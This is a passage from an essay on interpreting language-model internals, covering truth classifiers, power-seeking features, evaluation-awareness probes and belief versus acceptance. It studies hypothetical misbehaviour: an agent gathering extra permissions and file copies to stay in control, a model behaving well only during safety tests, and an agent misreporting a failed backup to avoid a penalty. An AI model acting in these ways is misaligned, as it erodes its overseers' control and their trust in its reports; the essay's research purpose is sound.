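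Better prompts wouldn't fix another weakness of the classifier. The training questions all had settled answers, so it may have learned to detect what people generally accept. Since most people accept that humans are conscious and doubt that language models are, such a classifier would give the same results whatever the model believed. Kaiser and Enderby consider the condition of use satisfied partly because the classifier's readings stay fairly stable when the model is instructed to lie. This stability shows that the classifier doesn't just predict the next word, but not that the model uses what the classifier reads. They propose steering the deception features while reading the truth classifier. If the classifier's reading changed along with the model's answers, steering would probably have changed a belief. If only the answers changed, the new claims of experience would conflict with the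 belief that the classifier detects. Berg's interpretation would gain support if the classifier already gave "yes" while the model was still denying experience.

### What a "power-seeking" feature shows

Suppose a feature is active on passages about coups, boardroom takeovers and machines that escape human control, and an automatic labeller calls it "power-seeking". The feature would probably also be active while a model summarises *Macbeth*. As with the detective novel, the activation would support the claim that the text is about seeking power, but not that the model seeks it. The label may also be wrong about the topic, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests.

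The feature might also be active when a model working as an agent requests administrator rights to clear a full disk. Administrator rights are a form of power, so a feature for the topic of power should be active here too, even though this case looks more like a motive. The request may also be only a means of finishing the job. If the model stops requesting the rights when someone offers another way to clear the disk, power for its own sake was not the goal.

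A motive is a disposition to bring something about, so the evidence for it has to cover many situations. A model that seeks power should take more access than it needs across otherwise unrelated tasks, and should give up something else to get it. If the feature represents that motive, reducing its activity should make these choices rarer without harming the model's ability to summarise *Macbeth*. If the summaries also get worse, the feature probably represents the concept of power, which the model needs both to seek power and to summarise the play.

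### Goals that no feature stands for

A search for motive features can also fail because a system may pursue a goal without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped to predict the program's moves, but no part of the program contained that rule. The tendency came from the combined effect of many other rules.

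Training might give a language model agent hundreds of small habits, such as asking for slightly broader permissions than it needs, keeping spare copies of its files and trying again after a refusal. Together, these habits could make the agent behave as if it were trying to stay in control, even though no direction in its activations represents control. Removing any one habit would hardly change the overall behaviour. Researchers who checked every feature for dangerous goals would find none, but they would be wrong to conclude that the model was safe.

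This argument shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are. Models represent some tasks compactly. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses "function vectors", which researchers calculate from a model's activations while it works through examples of a task. When such a vector is active, it leads the model to perform the task. A goal that affects many different decisions might also have a compact representation, because sharing one may be easier than learning each decision separately. An active goal feature may therefore be useful evidence that a model has the goal, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

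Even a representation that directs behaviour may not be an intention. People usually stick to an intention once they form it, whereas a model that plans to end a line of verse with "hat" can still be influenced by the alternative "cat". The philosopher Williams concludes that such plans lack the commitment of human intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out plan A. The recorded activations are consistent with both views.

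### Evaluation awareness or exam format

A model that can recognise safety tests might behave well only during them, so researchers have looked for "evaluation awareness" in activations. In 2025, Jord Nguyen and colleagues found that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. But test prompts often look different, as they may be neater, more self-contained or in multiple-choice form, and a probe could rely on any of these differences.

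A controlled test has to vary the format and the purpose separately:

| | Exam format | Conversational format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A standard benchmark question | The same question inside a casual message |
| Ordinary use | A student's pasted homework | A typical request for help |

A probe trained only on benchmark questions and typical requests can't distinguish a prompt's purpose from its format, because the two always change together in the training data. If the probe is then active on homework formatted like a benchmark and inactive on a casually worded test question, it tracks format. But if nothing in the casual question suggests a test, a model has no way to identify it as one, so a probe that doesn't flag it has made no mistake about the model's belief. The labels should therefore depend on what a careful reader could infer from the prompt, not on why the researchers wrote it.

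Format also affected the truth probes, whose direction changed when a question came before the statement. To check whether the colon at the end of the new prompt was responsible, Poulis and colleagues replaced it with a full stop and got consistent results in the relevant layers. They also tried several other instructions, which produced closely aligned directions. Similar checks would show whether an evaluation probe depends on punctuation, on the presence of a question or on something closer to a belief about being tested.

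A model's belief that it is being watched should also affect its behaviour. The model might act differently if it holds that belief, but it has no reason to if it merely recognises the topic of testing, as in the coding sessions about designing tests that Anthropic's tool flagged. Researchers could keep the prompt fixed, change the model's activations along the probe's direction, and check whether the model becomes more careful about breaking rules but not about spelling or arithmetic.

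### Whether internals are enough

Friedman and Duede argue that studying activations alone can never justify attributing beliefs, desires or intentions. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may, for the purposes of a trial, accept that a client is innocent without believing it. This acceptance guides what the lawyer says during the trial and has to be reasonably consistent, so it could meet most of the conditions for a belief.

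A belief stays much the same across contexts and responds to evidence, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. For example, a user might ask a model to assume for a story that a certain mushroom is edible, then mention having picked some for dinner. A model that had only accepted the assumption should now warn the user. A truth probe trained on plain statements has no examples that separate belief from acceptance, so its reading during the story can't show whether the model believes the mushroom is edible or has only accepted it.

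The argument has a precedent in neuroscience. Friedman and Duede cite John Krakauer and colleagues, who in 2017 criticised studying neural circuits without first studying behaviour. One example involves fish that use electric fields to find their way in the dark. Researchers had mapped how these fish responded to signals covering the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced signals in a small area. When the researchers tested signals confined to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

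*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's hidden belief from its behaviour. It uses answers to several different prompts, so that no single answer counts as the belief, and tests how well the inferred belief predicts what the model will do in new circumstances. The settings include Werewolf, a game in which some players must hide who they are, and screening for kidney disease.

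Philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations reply that behaviour is a poor guide to what a model believes. An economist can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers have complete access to the model's activations and can change them precisely. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar case for looking for desires inside models.

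The same behaviour can also have different causes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes tests of whether GPT-3 could reason about other people's false beliefs. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children, but small changes to the test stories made it do much worse, so it may have relied on patterns from its training text. Safety researchers face a harder version of this problem, because an honest model and a model that acts honestly only when its input looks like a test may give the same answers when tested.

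The claim that models offer little behaviour to study is weaker now than in 2024. Many models now work as agents that write code, send emails and choose tools, and these actions can reveal what they treat as true. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. A representation that never affected a model's behaviour would not meet Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, and Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals can produce important results. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that such work is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but when two models behave identically in every available test, researchers have only the internals left to study.

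Suppose an agent reports that a failed backup succeeded. If it misread the log, it should go on to delete the original files because it thinks they are safe, but if it knows that the backup failed, it should keep them. Researchers could also rerun the task with no penalty for a failed backup. If the false report disappears, that would suggest that the agent had been trying to avoid the penalty. Finally, they could shift the agent's representation of "the backup succeeded" towards true. An agent that had been lying should then start deleting the originals, while its report to the user would stay the same.
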